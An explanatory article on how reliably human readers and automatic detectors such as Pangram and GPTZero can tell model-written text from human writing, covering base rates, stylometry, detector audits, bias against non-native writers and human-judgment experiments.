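# Can human overseers reliably tell model-generated reasoning from human reasoning?

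## What has to be told apart and how success is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write essays, reports and arguments that can pass for a person's. People who review, moderate or supervise written work therefore often need to know whether a person or a model produced it. For instance, a reviewer at a research funder receives a report recommending that a clinical trial go ahead. The report weighs earlier studies and answers two objections. The reviewer has to decide whether a person did the reasoning, and may have only the text to judge by.

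Provenance-dependent oversight is any check whose value depends on knowing whether a person or a model wrote a text. The funder's review is an example if the funder treats the report as evidence that a qualified person has examined the trial.

### Ideas and prose

The reviewer's question has two parts that people often run together. Prose provenance is a matter of who wrote the words of a text, a person or a model. Idea provenance is a matter of who decided what the text says: its claims, steps of argument and organisation. Model-generated reasoning is an argument or justification that a model supplied, whoever then put it into words. (The working that some models write out before they answer also goes by the name of reasoning, but is a different thing.)

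*Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division to single sentences in peer reviews. It defines an "insight" as the proposition that a sentence expresses about the paper under review, apart from its wording. One reviewer may spot a weakness and use a model only to polish the sentence, while another leaves the criticism itself to the model. Both submit model-written prose, but only the first reviewer's insight is human.

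Since ideas and prose can each come from a person or a model, there are four combinations. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, sort their test documents this way, and everyday examples are easy to find:

- Human ideas, human prose: a teacher writes a pupil's end-of-year report from her own notes.
- Human ideas, AI prose: an engineer jots down why a bridge needs repair, and a model turns the notes into a formal letter.
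- AI ideas, human prose: a student asks a chatbot for an argument about the causes of the First World War, closes the window and writes the essay in his own words.
- AI ideas, AI prose: a shop owner asks for a blog post on choosing running shoes and publishes whatever comes back.

In August 2026, Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates whether a model wrote a text, labelled a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as 100% AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI". Paul Gigot, who edits the paper's opinion pages, defended the piece by saying that what matters is whether it reflects the author's original argument. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which describes the dispute and presents a detector for ideas, points out that Pangram's result was about the prose and Gigot's defence was about the ideas. Both could be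 right, but Gigot offered no chat logs or other record of the writing that would have shown where the argument came from.

Many documents fit more than one of the four combinations. Zou and colleagues took reviews written before 2022, copied three to five weaknesses from each, and had models expand them into full reviews. One of those models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, then judged how much of each sentence's content followed from the reviewer's own points. Between 69% and 86% of the sentences, depending on the model that wrote them, were hybrids in which part of the point came from the reviewer and the model added the rest.

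The line between human and AI prose is also unclear. Desai and colleagues count a human text as AI prose once a model has edited it at all, and the lightest edits in one of their datasets changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only when the editing passes a set threshold. A letter whose grammar a model has corrected can therefore count as AI prose in one study and human prose in another, so the same verdict on it can be right in one and wrong in the other. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, concludes that error rates have no clear meaning until someone defines what counts as AI-written.

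### Error rates and base rates

Four numbers matter when measuring success. Accuracy is the share of all texts that a judge, whether a reader or a detector, labels correctly. The true positive rate is the share of AI-written texts that the judge calls AI-written. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the judge calls AI-written. The base rate is the share of all texts that are AI-written, which depends on the setting, not the judge.

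Many tests use equal numbers of human and AI texts. For example, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, gave admissions officers up to 100 essays each, 50 of them probably by people and 50 probably by AI. On a half-and-half test, a coin toss scores 50%, and accuracy is the average of the share of AI texts caught and the share of human texts left unflagged. That average doesn't show how the errors divide between the two kinds of text. Suppose one detector catches 81% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, while a second catches 99% and wrongly flags 19%. Both score 90%. But if only 100 of 1,000 texts are AI-written, the first detector flags 90 texts, of which 81 (90%) are AI-written, and the second flags 270, of which 99 (37%) are.

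Suppose a weak judge reads the same 1,000 texts, with a 60% true positive rate and a 40% false positive rate. This reader correctly flags 60 of the 100 AI texts and wrongly flags 360 of the 900 human ones, so only 14% of the 420 flagged texts are AI-written. A text picked at random already had a 10% chance of being AI-written, so a flag from this reader is only weak evidence. The reader is right about 60% of the texts, while someone who called every text human would be right about 90%. A detector with a 95% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate flags 95 AI texts and 9 human ones, so 91% of its flagged texts are AI-written.

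*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), which deals with AI-made images and video, gives the general formula. In words:

share of flags that are right = (base rate × true positive rate) ÷ (base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

With the reader and the detector unchanged, the result swings widely as the base rate moves:

| Base rate | Reader (60% true positives, 40% false positives): flags that are right | Detector (95% true positives, 1% false positives): flags that are right |
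|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 49% |
| 10% | 14% | 91% |
| 24% | 32% | 97% |
| 50% | 60% | 99% |

False positives matter most when AI texts are rare. In Schnell's example, a detector catches 95% of AI texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. When 1% of the texts are AI-generated, only 16% of its flags are correct, compared with 95% when half the texts are AI-generated.

Each of these base rates is plausible in some setting. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most central ones. It also cites an audit of American newspapers from summer 2025 in which roughly 9% of articles showed AI use. Isley and colleagues found that 56% of applicants to a public policy master's programme in 2025 had submitted at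 least one essay that was probably mostly AI-generated, although the programme forbade it. An equally skilled judge could do well on admissions essays and badly on newspaper articles because the base rates differ.

The detector with 95% and 1% is only an illustration, and the best detectors now do better on texts written entirely by a model. Across 24 benchmark datasets, Desai and colleagues found that Pangram and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model from Google, each caught 97% of such texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%. But a detector with a very low false positive rate can still miss many texts that a model has rewritten. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts (0.02%). Among abstracts that a model had rewritten, the detector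 classified 26.5% as fully human in the social sciences and 45.2% in the health sciences.

### What "reliable" means for three users

A researcher who estimates a trend can live with a great many wrong labels, because nobody acts on any single one. What the researcher needs is to know the error rates, which makes it possible to work back from the flags to the true share:

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

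The weak reader above flagged 42% of the texts. Subtracting 40% and dividing by 20% gives 10%, which is exactly right. But small mistakes about the error rates grow in the division. If the researcher believes the reader's false positive rate is 39% when it is 40%, the estimate rises from 10% to 14%. For the 95% and 1% detector, the same one-point mistake raises the estimate only to 11%.

Visokay and colleagues do a far more elaborate version of this calculation for 5.1 million web pages. They estimate how often their detectors raise false alarms from pages published before 2022, when hardly any AI text existed, and how often they miss AI text from labelled test sets. They let both rates vary, for instance by language, and include the remaining uncertainty in their final range of 22.9% to 24.4%. Isley and colleagues use a similar check. Their detector flagged virtually no essays from the years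 before ChatGPT, so false alarms must be rare. They add that their 56% is probably too low, since a detector tuned to avoid flagging human writing may miss a good deal of AI text.

To measure a trend, the researcher also needs the detector's error rates to stay constant, or has to track how they change. Pangram's miss rate on rewritten abstracts varied strongly with the version of the model that rewrote them. The raw count of flagged texts could therefore fall from one year to the next because writers had switched to a newer model, even if AI use had not fallen.

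A moderator deciding whether to remove a post has to judge each post individually, but can usually restore it after a complaint. The useful measures are the share of removals that are correct, given the forum's actual proportion of AI-written posts, and the number of human writers who lose a post. If a forum gets 10,000 posts a day and 1% are AI-written, a detector with a 95% true positive rate and a 0.5% false positive rate will catch 95 AI posts a day and wrongly flag about 50 human ones. Removing every flagged post would therefore be a mistake roughly one time in three.

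*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) uses that 0.5% as an example of a strict "policy cap". Detectors usually produce a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which a text counts as AI-written. A higher cutoff falsely flags fewer human writers but misses more AI text. Chicago Booth's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use* recommends that an institution first decide the highest rate of false accusations it will accept, then set the cutoff to stay within it. Of the tools Jabarian and Imas tested, only Pangram met the 0.5% cap without losing accuracy. The forum example suggests that even this cap is too high for automatic removal where AI posts are rare, though a moderator could still use the flags to choose which posts to read closely.

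An official who accuses a person needs much more, because someone wrongly accused may lose a degree or a job. Desai and colleagues argue that falsely accusing a human writer is far worse than missing an AI text, so any serious detector needs a false positive rate near zero. Even a low average rate may not apply to the writer in question. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native speakers of English. Those detectors are now old, and Isley and colleagues found no such bias against international applicants in the newer one they used. An official still has to ask whether the published false positive rate was measured on writers like the accused.

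A correct flag does not prove misconduct. Schnell lays out the chain of inference from flag to misconduct: the text resembles model output, so a model produced it, so this person used a model, so this person broke the rules. Each inference needs its own evidence. The last one fails wherever the rules allow people to polish their own work with a model, and *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that detectors flag an unacceptably large share of reviews that comply with such a rule.

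Courts have looked at the whole body of evidence. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), a New York judge annulled a university's finding against a first-year student whose essay had scored 100% on the detector Turnitin. The university's own code required a preponderance of the relevant information, meaning that guilt had to be more likely than not, but the official who turned down the appeal had ignored results from two other detectors that pointed to a human writer. The judge also found that a later email from the professor had weakened the charge, and that the same official had decided both the case and the appeal. The judge did not rule that detectors do not work. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that, in a Minnesota case, the court found substantial evidence for the university's decision to expel a student over exam answers.

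The *Casework note* from the OIA, which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, puts the burden of proof on the institution. The institution must weigh a detector's output against other evidence, such as notes, drafts and earlier work, and may hold an oral examination on the content of the submission. Schnell favours questioning because an examiner can choose each question based on the last answer, while a detector has only the submitted text. An oral examination tests the reasoning more directly than any measure of style, though a student who has carefully studied a chatbot's argument may defend it as well as one who thought of it alone.

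## Measuring style: from Burrows's Delta to trained detectors

An examiner who cannot question the writer has only the text, and most tools for judging a text's origin measure its style. Stylometry infers who wrote a text from features of its style, such as word frequencies and sentence patterns. It provides evidence only about who wrote the words, since wording habits don't show who thought of an argument.

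Most stylometric methods start from the most common words, such as "the", "of" and "but". Programs that sort documents by topic usually discard these words. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) explains that stylometry keeps them because every text contains them, topic affects them little, and writers find it hard to control them consistently. A journalist who moves from gardening to tax law will change nearly all her nouns, but she will probably use "but" and "which" about as often. *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026) traces the idea to Mosteller and Wallace, who used such words to study the authorship of the *Federalist Papers*, the essays that defended the proposed American constitution.

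### Burrows's Delta

John Burrows, a literary scholar, introduced the measure called Delta in the early 2000s, and it is still a standard baseline. It compares a disputed text with samples from several candidate authors and gives each candidate a distance. The candidate with the smallest distance is the likeliest author. The calculation has four steps:

1. List the most frequent words in a reference collection of texts. Burrows used 150 words from the verse of 25 English Restoration poets, according to *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'*. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) gives 50 to 500 as the usual range.
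2. For each word, work out its average frequency across the collection and its standard deviation, which measures how much the frequency usually varies from text to text.
3. Turn each frequency in the disputed text and in the candidates' samples into a z-score, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. A z-score of +1 means that the text uses the word one standard deviation more often than average.
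4. For each candidate, take the difference between the two z-scores for every word, ignore the minus signs, and average the differences.

As a formula, with n words:

Delta = (1/n) × Σ |z(word in disputed text) − z(word in candidate's text)|

Here is an invented example with three words and two candidates, Ames and Bell. Frequencies are per 1,000 words, with z-scores in brackets.

| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Disputed text | Ames | Bell |
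|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 65 (+0.5) | 50 (−1.0) | 66 (+0.6) |
| of | 30 | 5 | 27 (−0.6) | 26 (−0.8) | 33 (+0.6) |
| but | 5 | 1 | 6.5 (+1.5) | 6 (+1.0) | 4 (−1.0) |

For Ames the differences are 1.5, 0.2 and 0.5, which average 0.73. For Bell they are 0.1, 1.2 and 2.5, which average 1.27. Delta therefore points to Ames.

The raw frequencies would have favored Bell, whose counts differ from the disputed text by 9.5 in total, against 16.5 for Ames. Nearly all of the difference for Ames comes from "the", which is so common that it outweighs the other two words. The z-scores give the three words similar weight. Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution*, tested how much this matters by having a program group 75 German novels by 25 authors. Without z-scores, words outside the 100 most common had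 almost no influence, and the program grouped the novels poorly. With z-scores, the best variant of Delta put most novels with others by the same author.

Stein and Argamon point out in *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* that the averages cancel when one z-score is subtracted from another, so Bell's difference for "but" is (6.5 − 4) ÷ 1 = 2.5. Once the words are chosen, the reference collection affects Delta only through the standard deviations. Stein and Argamon conclude that Delta suits only documents of the same well-defined type.

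Delta also returns a nearest candidate even if none of the candidates wrote the text. *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* cites a 2009 survey that described attribution as broadly solved when the list of candidates is fixed and there is plenty of text. The survey listed open candidate lists, changes of genre and very short texts as harder cases. A moderator who asks whether a model wrote a 100-word post may face all three.

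### The style of models

O'Sullivan's *Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing* used Delta to compare short stories by people with stories by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 70B, all written to the same prompts. Each model's stories formed a tight cluster, while the human stories were much more scattered, according to University College Cork's *New study reveals that AI cannot fully write like a human*.

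Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, studied how style changes with register, the kind of language that suits a situation. They took 50 human-written college essays and 50 human-written Wikipedia entries, had ChatGPT write on the same topics, and counted 27 common grammatical words. The human essays differed clearly from the human Wikipedia entries. With one set of prompts, ChatGPT's essays and entries were almost indistinguishable from each other. With a second set, they differed more, but still less than the human ones did.

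ChatGPT also relied on nouns more than verbs. It used more nouns made from other words (such as "implementation"), put more adjectives before nouns and joined more phrases with "and". It used fewer past-tense verbs, adverbs and third-person pronouns. But within a single register, ChatGPT's texts varied about as much as the texts by many different people. The researchers had not expected this, and it fits poorly with O'Sullivan's tight clusters. The model was GPT-3.5, so the details may not hold for its successors.

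Model-written arguments also show signs of a recognisable style. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 argumentative texts by experts, 75 by other people and 75 by newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models used groups of three parallel phrases nearly twice as often as the experts, while people asked rhetorical questions more than twice as often as the models. The models also expressed twice as much hesitation that wasn't tied to any particular evidence, but the prompt told them to engage with uncertainty, which may account for some of this.

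The largest of these comparisons is *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026), from Boston University. The researchers collected about 5,000 human texts from Wikipedia, the instruction site WikiHow, scientific abstracts, Reddit answers and Reddit stories, and had eight models write about 40,000 texts of the same kinds. They reduced each text to 14 measurements, such as sentence length and the share of punctuation, and fitted a simple weighted formula to separate human from AI texts.

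Two measurements did most to distinguish AI texts from human ones across models and domains. The AI texts scored about two standard deviations higher on lexical diversity, which is how varied a text's vocabulary is, and about one standard deviation higher on entropy, which is how evenly a text spreads its use of words. Jabarian and Imas's audit of detectors, described below, supports the lexical diversity result with different texts. In each of its six genres and for each of its four models, the AI passages had a higher ratio of different words to total words than the matched human passages.

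The formula labelled 92% of texts correctly on a test set split evenly between human and model writing. Its accuracy ranged from 99% for a small Qwen model to 79% for GPT-OSS 120B. In all four model families, the larger model's writing was harder to distinguish from human writing, though only slightly in one family. On two commercial models tested separately, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, the formula's accuracy was 82% and 79%. Simple measurements of style may therefore become less useful as models improve, although the study tested too few models to settle that.

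Shan and colleagues then had three of the models edit 1,000 human texts, using 31 instructions that ranged from correcting grammar to paraphrasing, which produced about 273,000 edited versions. Lexical diversity rose slightly and entropy fell slightly, whereas a weaker form of generation should have raised both a little. The most consistent change was a drop in the share of content words (nouns, main verbs and the like) relative to grammatical ones, a measurement that had been of little use for spotting generated text.

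As a result, the 14 measurements separated edited texts from generated ones much better than from human ones. The formula's AUC was 0.98 for edited against generated texts and 0.80 for edited against human ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen text of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen text of the other, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Editing does leave other traces. EditLens, a neural network trained to estimate how heavily a model has edited a text, scored 0.97 at telling edited texts from human ones. It had an advantage because the editing instructions came from the paper that introduced it. Even when it wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, it caught only 91% of edited ones, and a 5% false-positive rate is far too high for accusing anyone.

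### Two kinds of detector

Automatic detectors fall into two main families. One measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and the other learns from labelled examples. (General-purpose models such as Gemini 4 Carbon can also do the job if someone simply asks them for a verdict.)

A language model reads a text from the beginning and gives every possible next word a probability. After "The capital of France is", it gives "Paris" a high one. Perplexity summarises how surprised the model is by the words that actually follow. If it typically gives the actual next word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Models tend to write likely words, so low perplexity suggests a machine. (This is a different quantity from the entropy in the Boston University study, which depends only on how often each word appears in the text. A text can use a wide vocabulary evenly while each word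 remains easy to predict from the ones before it.)

Perplexity alone is a crude test. Plain human prose is predictable too, and a model asked for a recipe for seaweed jam will write words that surprise a detector that never saw the request. Later methods therefore compare the text with something else:

- **Fast-DetectGPT** asks whether the text is more probable than its near neighbours. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, explain the idea behind its predecessor, DetectGPT: model-written text tends to sit on a local peak of probability, so small changes make it less likely. DetectGPT reworded the text many times to test this. Fast-DetectGPT saves time by sampling alternative words from a model's predictions at each position.
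- **Binoculars** uses two related models. It measures how surprising the text is to one of them, then divides by how surprising the two models find each other's predictions for the same passage. Suppose the models' mutual surprise at the jam recipe is 4.0, on a logarithmic scale. A model-written recipe might score 3.2 ÷ 4.0 = 0.8 and a human one 4.1 ÷ 4.0 = 1.03. The division allows for the odd subject, which affects both numbers.

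To build a trained detector, a developer collects texts known to be by people or by models and trains a neural network to tell them apart. The developer doesn't need to choose which features the network uses. Pangram is one such detector. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* describes how its developers pair human texts with closely matching model-written "mirrors", which stops the network from relying on topic. The developers also look for examples the detector gets wrong and retrain it on those.

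The same paper describes GPTZero, another commercial detector, as a trained neural network, whereas Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says it relies on perplexity and on how much perplexity varies through a text. GPTZero is closed-source, so outsiders cannot easily check either description.

Baidya and colleagues compared the two families of detectors on answers by people, ChatGPT and Mistral 7B. Five trained networks reached an AUC of at least 0.994 on texts like their training data, while perplexity alone reached about 0.91. But every trained network did worse when it was trained on one collection and tested on the other. Commercial companies try to avoid this problem by retraining their detectors as new models appear.

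Neither kind of detector can provide evidence for its verdict. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) contrasts them with plagiarism checkers, which can show the passage a student copied. A detector gives a label and a score, and people can easily mistake the score for the probability that the student cheated.

### Jabarian and Imas's audit

Detector companies report high accuracy for their own products. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text for Pangram 3.0, and 99.76% average accuracy with 0.08% false positives for GPTZero. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas at the University of Chicago tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI, and a free one based on RoBERTa.

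The study used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, drawn from news, blogs, product reviews, restaurant reviews, novels and résumés. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote the same number of passages on similar topics and at similar lengths. Each detector gives a text a score from 0 to 1, and the first two columns below use a cutoff of 0.5. The ranges cover the four models.

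| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed | AI passages missed when false positives may not exceed 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.1–0.4% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 100% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 0.8–23% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | over 99% |

RoBERTa's low miss rate is worthless because it flagged nearly everything. Its developers had trained it on GPT-2, a model from 2019.

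The last column adjusts each detector's cutoff to meet the researchers' strict policy cap of 0.5% on false positives. Pangram could meet the cap with a looser cutoff than 0.5, so it caught more AI text. GPTZero's miss rate was 100% because its scores were so bunched together that any cutoff from 0.1 to 0.9 gave a false positive rate of 0.7%, and it could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. With a 1% cap, its miss rate fell back to between 0.2% and 2.9%, so a small change in the cap can make the same detector useless or quite good.

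Short passages were harder to classify. On about 160 human passages of under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% in any one genre as AI-written, and GPTZero up to 3.3%. OriginalityAI rejected some of these passages as too short. Miss rates were highest for short news items by Claude Opus 4, at 22% for Pangram and 44% for GPTZero. But these percentages imply that there were only nine such items, of which Pangram missed two and GPTZero four.

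The audit has limits that favour the detectors. Jabarian and Imas set the cutoffs for the caps on the same passages they used to measure the errors. The human texts came from public collections that the companies could have trained on. Every AI passage was wholly model-written, so the audit did not test edited text. The University of Chicago and Google's cloud research programme funded the work, and the researchers declared no conflict of interest.

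### Newer audits

Later tests have mostly confirmed the low false positive rates. Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all written before ChatGPT was released. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), of which 16 were fiction. Of the 297 passages that newer models wrote from a brief prompt, Pangram missed none, GPTZero missed two and Originality.ai missed one. All three did worse when the models imitated a particular author.

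*Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the pages that AI search engines cite, found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 of their pre-2022 web pages, and it flagged two.

The true error rate can be above zero even when a small sample contains no errors. The last column below gives the highest true error rate that would produce as few errors as the sample contained at least one time in twenty, if the texts were a random sample.

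| Test of Pangram | Human texts | Wrongly flagged | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 | 0 | 1.5% |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 | 0 | 0.15% |
| Visokay and colleagues | 20,100 | 2 | 0.03% |

Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives a false positive rate of 0.004% on academic essays, or 1 in 25,000, and compares it with the 0.51% Turnitin reports for its own detector. To confirm Pangram's figure, an outsider would need to run the detector on about 75,000 human essays and get no false positives. None of the tests above used nearly that many texts, and web pages are a different kind of writing from essays.

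Two good detectors can also disagree about real documents. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles Pangram had labelled AI and 500 it had labelled human. GPTZero classified 108 of the first group as human and 10 of the second as AI or mixed. The articles' true origin is unknown, so the comparison can't show which detector was right. But the two disagreed on 12% of the articles, far more than the error rates in the audits would suggest. One likely reason is that journalists mix their own writing with a model's, while each text in the audits was written entirely by a person or entirely by a model.

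Several evaluations have ties to companies that could benefit from the results. Bradley Emi and Max Spero, who co-wrote the newspaper study, also wrote Pangram's technical report, and Emi co-wrote EditLens. GPTZero gave Isley and colleagues free access for their study of admissions essays, though they got similar results with Pangram. These ties are a reason to give more weight to results that a second group has obtained with its own texts. They don't make the findings wrong, and the tests by Epoch AI and by Jabarian and Imas point to similar conclusions.

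### Non-native writers

The 2023 experiment on non-native writers, by Weixin Liang and colleagues, used essays from TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students. The seven detectors wrongly flagged most of these essays but were almost perfect on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The likely explanation, given in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), is that writers with a smaller English vocabulary choose more predictable words. The essays that all seven detectors flagged did have especially low perplexity.

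The researchers tested this by changing the vocabulary. When ChatGPT replaced words in the TOEFL essays to sound more like a native speaker, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. When it simplified the American essays, the detectors flagged more. Detectors meant to catch ChatGPT use could therefore flag an essay that a student wrote alone but miss it after ChatGPT revised it.

Comparing two groups of writers is a problem when the groups also differ in their topics and assignments. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) avoided this in *Style as a Confound* by comparing each document with its edited version. They used 135,389 documents by non-native writers, mostly academic papers and application essays, which native-speaking editors had corrected. On the documents from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 free detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Binoculars flagged almost nothing, Fast-DetectGPT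 flagged 25%, and four simpler measures of predictability flagged nearly everything.

Professional editing lowered the rate for MAGE, a trained detector, from 17% to 8%. It raised the rate for Fast-DetectGPT from 25% to 32%, perhaps because the editors replaced unusual phrasing with more conventional, and so more predictable, English. This complicates the explanation from the 2023 experiment, because editing should have lowered both rates if non-native wording were the whole problem.

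The near-100% rates call for some caution. Park and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.5 for every detector, although some of the scores were not designed for one, and a better cutoff would have lowered the worst figures. They had no native writers for comparison and tested no commercial detectors. One of the researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the documents and has an interest in how detectors treat edited text. Korean government grants paid for the research.

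The evidence on commercial detectors is more reassuring. In essays of 250 to 500 words, Isley and colleagues found no bias against international applicants or against applicants who had taken TOEFL or a similar test. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, Turnitin reported that its detector treated native and non-native writers differently only in texts below its 300-word minimum. The paper also raises the concern that detectors may be biased against autistic writers, but the evidence so far is anecdotal.

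The change since 2023 is large, but the newer evidence comes only from applicants to a competitive American master's programme. They write better English than most learners, so a detector that is fair to them could still misclassify a beginner's writing. Short answers still carry a risk of misclassification, whoever writes them.

When a researcher writes a paper in Korean and has a model translate it into English, the ideas are hers but the English words are the model's, so flagging the paper is not the same mistake as flagging unaided writing. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the documentation for Pangram 4.1 lists AI translations as outside the detector's scope. A university that runs such a paper through Pangram anyway still gets an ordinary score.

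## How well ordinary readers do

Most people who wonder where a text came from judge it by reading it rather than running it through a detector. In experiments, ordinary readers with no special practice in spotting model-written prose have often done little better than chance. Reported accuracy was 87.6% in one 2026 study, but its readers and its method were both unusual.

### The early experiments

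For *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues recruited 780 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each person read five stories, local news articles or recipes, each a little over 100 words long. Some came from people and the rest from GPT-2 or its successor GPT-3, depending on the group.

Readers correctly judged whether a person or a model wrote a passage 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when it was GPT-3. The GPT-3 groups called about two thirds of all passages human, so they recognized only about 36% of the model's texts and mistook about the same share of the human texts for the model's. They were roughly as confident as the GPT-2 readers.

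The researchers also analysed 150 of the readers' explanations. Comments about form, such as spelling and tone, were nearly twice as common as comments about content. Readers often drew opposite conclusions from the same feature. Some attributed spelling mistakes to a careless person, while others attributed them to a clumsy machine, including one who wrote that AI usually "has terrible grammer".

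Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of training on 1,170 new readers. One group got written advice on what to look for, the second got three practice passages with answers and explanations, and the third practised on three pairs of passages. The second method worked best, but it raised accuracy only to 55%. Most of that gain came from the stories, and the improvement was not statistically significant in any single genre. The training took a few minutes, so the result shows little about the effect of longer practice.

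### Mistaken cues

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, looked more closely at why readers go wrong. They used the short descriptions that people write about themselves on job, dating and home-rental sites, and trained language models to produce similar ones. In the three main experiments, accuracy was between 50% and 52%. Paying readers for correct answers didn't help, and neither did telling them after each answer whether they had been right. (Three further experiments brought the total to 4,600 people.)

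The readers agreed with one another slightly more often than chance would produce, so they must have shared some mistaken ideas about how models write. To find these ideas, the researchers compared the features that made readers call a profile AI-generated with the features that actually distinguished the AI profiles.

| Feature of the profile | What readers took it to mean | What it actually indicated |
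|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | AI | AI |
| Repetition | AI | AI |
| Grammatical mistakes | AI | Human |
| Long words and unusual word pairs | AI | Human |
| First-person pronouns and family topics | Human | Neither |
| Greater length and a focus on past events | Human | Neither |

Readers can't use the word "I" or mentions of family to tell a model's writing from a person's, because a model that has learned from thousands of profiles uses them about as often as people do. This is true even of a sentence that sounds like a person talking about her life, such as "I love cooking with my daughters."

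Readers would have done better if they had relied on fewer cues, because the misleading ones cancelled out the useful evidence in the profiles. Jakesch and colleagues asked a separate group whether each profile was nonsensical or repetitive, without mentioning AI. Labelling a profile AI-generated whenever at least a third of its raters said yes was correct 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for people who had to identify the source directly.

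When most readers make the same mistake, asking more of them and taking a majority vote would not correct it. Someone who knows readers' shared mistakes can also exploit them. In the three further experiments, the researchers trained programs on readers' earlier judgments to pick out AI profiles likely to seem human. Readers called 65.7% of those profiles human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles people had written.

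### Three studies from 2026

Three more recent studies reached very different results. *TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026) tested people on ten genres of writing. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected judgments of news through a website called JudgeGPT. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) covered nine languages.

| Study | Readers | Texts | What readers did | Result |
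|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalashnikova and colleagues | 214 participants | 500, half of them AI-written | Labelled texts as human or AI | About 59% correct |
| Loth and colleagues | 1,054 participants | News fragments, about 98% of them AI-written | Rated each fragment on a scale from machine to human | No significant difference between ratings of human and AI texts |
| Wang and colleagues | 19 researchers and students who worked on language models | 16 collections, from tweets to peer reviews | Mostly picked the human text from a pair | 87.6% correct on average |

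The *TURING* result is based on the 7,943 judgments left after the researchers removed those of poor quality. These readers scored 59%, which is better than chance but close to the weak judge in the first section, most of whose flags were wrong when AI texts were rare. They leaned slightly towards calling texts human. Two automatic detectors scored 88% on the same mix of texts.

The JudgeGPT result is harder to interpret. Participants rated texts on a slider from 0 (certainly machine) to 100 (certainly human), and the main test compared the average ratings of the human and AI texts. An average near 50 could come from readers who were all unsure or from confident readers who disagreed, so it doesn't mean that people were right half the time.

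If the judgments followed the same 98-to-2 split as the texts, only about 46 of the 2,318 concerned human writing, so the test could have missed a small ability to tell the two apart. The paper also reports that each of the 1,054 participants rated at least five fragments, which would make more than 5,000 judgments, not 2,318. The study is therefore weak evidence that people have no such ability, although, like the older experiments, it found no large one.

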